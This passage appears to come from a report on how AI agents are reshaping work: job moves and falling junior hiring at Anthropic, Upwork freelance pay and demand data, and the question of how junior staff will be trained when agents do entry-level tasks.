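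Some people's jobs changed completely. One team at Anthropic used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 it started using AI to write them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Such moves are easier at a fast-growing company than at one with flat sales, which may have no other team that needs people.

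Junior engineers found it harder to get hired at Anthropic. Their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If the technical staff grew by more than half over that period, Anthropic still ended up with more junior engineers than it had at the start. But technical hiring would have had to triple for the number of junior hires to hold steady. Advertised openings for juniors have also fallen steeply since December.

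Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be an early indicator of what will happen elsewhere. But outside researchers have questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The newspaper said that Anthropic might list its shares as early as November, and an account of how much its staff achieve with Claude could help attract investors. Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

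The study also has no comparison group. Junior hiring in technology was weak at many companies by 2025, and Anthropic can attract experienced engineers whom most employers can't. Its staff also get new models early and feel what one of them called "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. The finding that attention becomes the bottleneck is more likely to apply elsewhere, because Chen and Stratton found something similar in code review at hundreds of other firms.

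### Freelance work for people who know AI

Freelance markets react quickly to changes in demand, because a client who no longer needs someone doesn't post the job. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and more hours.

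MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) compares AI-related freelance jobs with other freelance jobs, using data up to April 2026. Among fixed-price jobs, AI-related ones had budgets about 52% higher than other jobs of the same type posted in the same month. Among hourly jobs, the advertised rate was only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So the AI-related projects were bigger, but an hour of work paid about the same. These figures don't show that AI caused the difference, since clients with large projects may be more likely to want AI in them.

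Upwork has advertised a much larger benefit in *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, where it reports that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. The two figures are compatible if AI-related work is mostly in fields that pay well anyway, such as software development. The 1.5% figure compares jobs within the same field, so it is the better guide for a freelancer deciding whether to add AI to an existing service. The 40% figure also measures what freelancers earned, not the pay clients advertised.

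Counts of new AI jobs are few and rough. Upwork says it has about 80,000 AI specialists, but these are people offering their services, and some may not have work. Only 2.3% of the US job postings that Borri and colleagues studied mentioned AI tools, and many of those were presumably for existing jobs with a new requirement.

According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%, so total income from these contracts rose about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). Over 2025, postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork's managers said AI had mainly hurt contracts worth $500 or less.

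Entry-level projects fell the most, by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking called for expert-level experience, so a beginner who lost small writing or coding jobs couldn't easily move into AI-related work.

Expertise did not guarantee work either. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* summarises a study in which high-earning freelancers lost more work and more pay than others. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became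 more useful. Clients seem to have decided that, with AI, a cheaper freelancer was good enough.

### Whether people will keep the new tasks

Upwork describes the replacement of freelancers by AI as "limited and transitional", but it earns fees from freelance work and so has an interest in that conclusion. A better argument for optimism is that when agents make one part of a job much faster, the slowest remaining part determines how much gets done, and people who can do that part become more valuable. At present, that part tends to be review, judgement or dealing with customers.

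But model makers have a strong incentive to automate whatever slows their customers down. Code review is the clearest example. Using data from before August 2026, Chen and Stratton found that code review was limiting output. By late November, according to Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article, Anthropic had launched Claude Ship, which lets agents review, fix and approve code changes. If it works well, engineers could lose much of the checking they recently took on. The website team that moved into writing prompts and tests for Claude could face the same problem.

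People will probably keep some tasks longer than others, such as deciding what a company wants and answering for the result when a payment goes to the wrong supplier. An agent can recommend a decision, but the company is still responsible for it. These tasks may not employ many people, though. If one manager can approve the work of 50 agents, a human will still be responsible for that work, but most of the wages for it will no longer go to people. Employment therefore depends on how many hours the remaining human tasks take. Demand for review could rise if output grows faster than agents' need for supervision shrinks, or fall if it grows more slowly.

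So far, the new tasks have tended to go to experienced people. Hiring managers at Anthropic now give more weight to autonomy and judgement, and less to technical knowledge. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, the company's co-founder Jack Clark says it now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

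This can be consistent with the customer-support experiment, in which the least experienced workers gained most, because that experiment measured how well people did a job they already had. An assistant that makes a beginner nearly as good as an expert helps the beginner as long as the employer still needs a person to do the task. When an agent can do the whole task, the beginner's improved skill is worth little. Freelancers seem to face both effects, with clients paying less for expertise in routine work and demanding more of it in AI projects.

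### How juniors will learn

Employers have traditionally trained people by giving them simple work that needed doing anyway. If agents do that work, training becomes a separate expense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data show young people's employment falling in occupations exposed to AI. *AI shutting the door on entry-level jobs, Gartner finds* (Robbie, 2026) reports that nearly one in four organisations have stopped hiring for entry-level jobs as automation spreads.

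When a company hires fewer juniors, the consequences take years to appear. Suppose it needs 100 senior engineers and ten leave each year. Juniors take five years to become senior, and half leave before then, so the company has to hire 20 a year. If it hires only four, it saves money and still has enough seniors for five years. After that, only two juniors a year are ready to replace the ten departing seniors. The company could recruit from competitors, but not if they have also cut junior hiring, and each has a reason to let the others pay for training. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) warns of such a shortage. Better models might reduce the number of seniors a company needs before the shortage arrives, but an employer that relies on this risks having too few.

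When AI takes over simple work, people can lose the training that came with it, as an example from Neely shows. One company in Anthropic's interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. But analysts learn which results to doubt by writing those queries and defending the results. One of Anthropic's security engineers had seen Claude propose a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have noticed the danger.

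Juniors who do get hired may learn less from their colleagues. Some engineers in the 2025 survey reported fewer mentoring opportunities because people now took their questions to Claude first. Others said they were learning faster and taking on work they would once have avoided. Both can be true, since a model can explain an unfamiliar programming language at any hour but may lack the information to explain why the team abandoned a design two years ago.

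Workers can also learn from AI. In the customer-support experiment, staff who had used the assistant for a while still did better than before when an outage made it unavailable, so they had learned from its suggestions. This may not carry over to work where feedback is slower. A support customer soon makes clear whether an answer helped, while a poor decision about how to structure a large program can take months to cause trouble.

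Some employers are changing how they train people. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that engineers who work in pairs used to work through hard problems together and now learn by watching how a colleague uses the tools. At one law firm in the interviews, AI drafts some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write, so juniors now review the drafts alongside senior lawyers. This gives juniors practice in judging documents, but it takes up the time of senior lawyers, whose attention is already scarce. The practice is too new for any of those juniors to have become senior lawyers.
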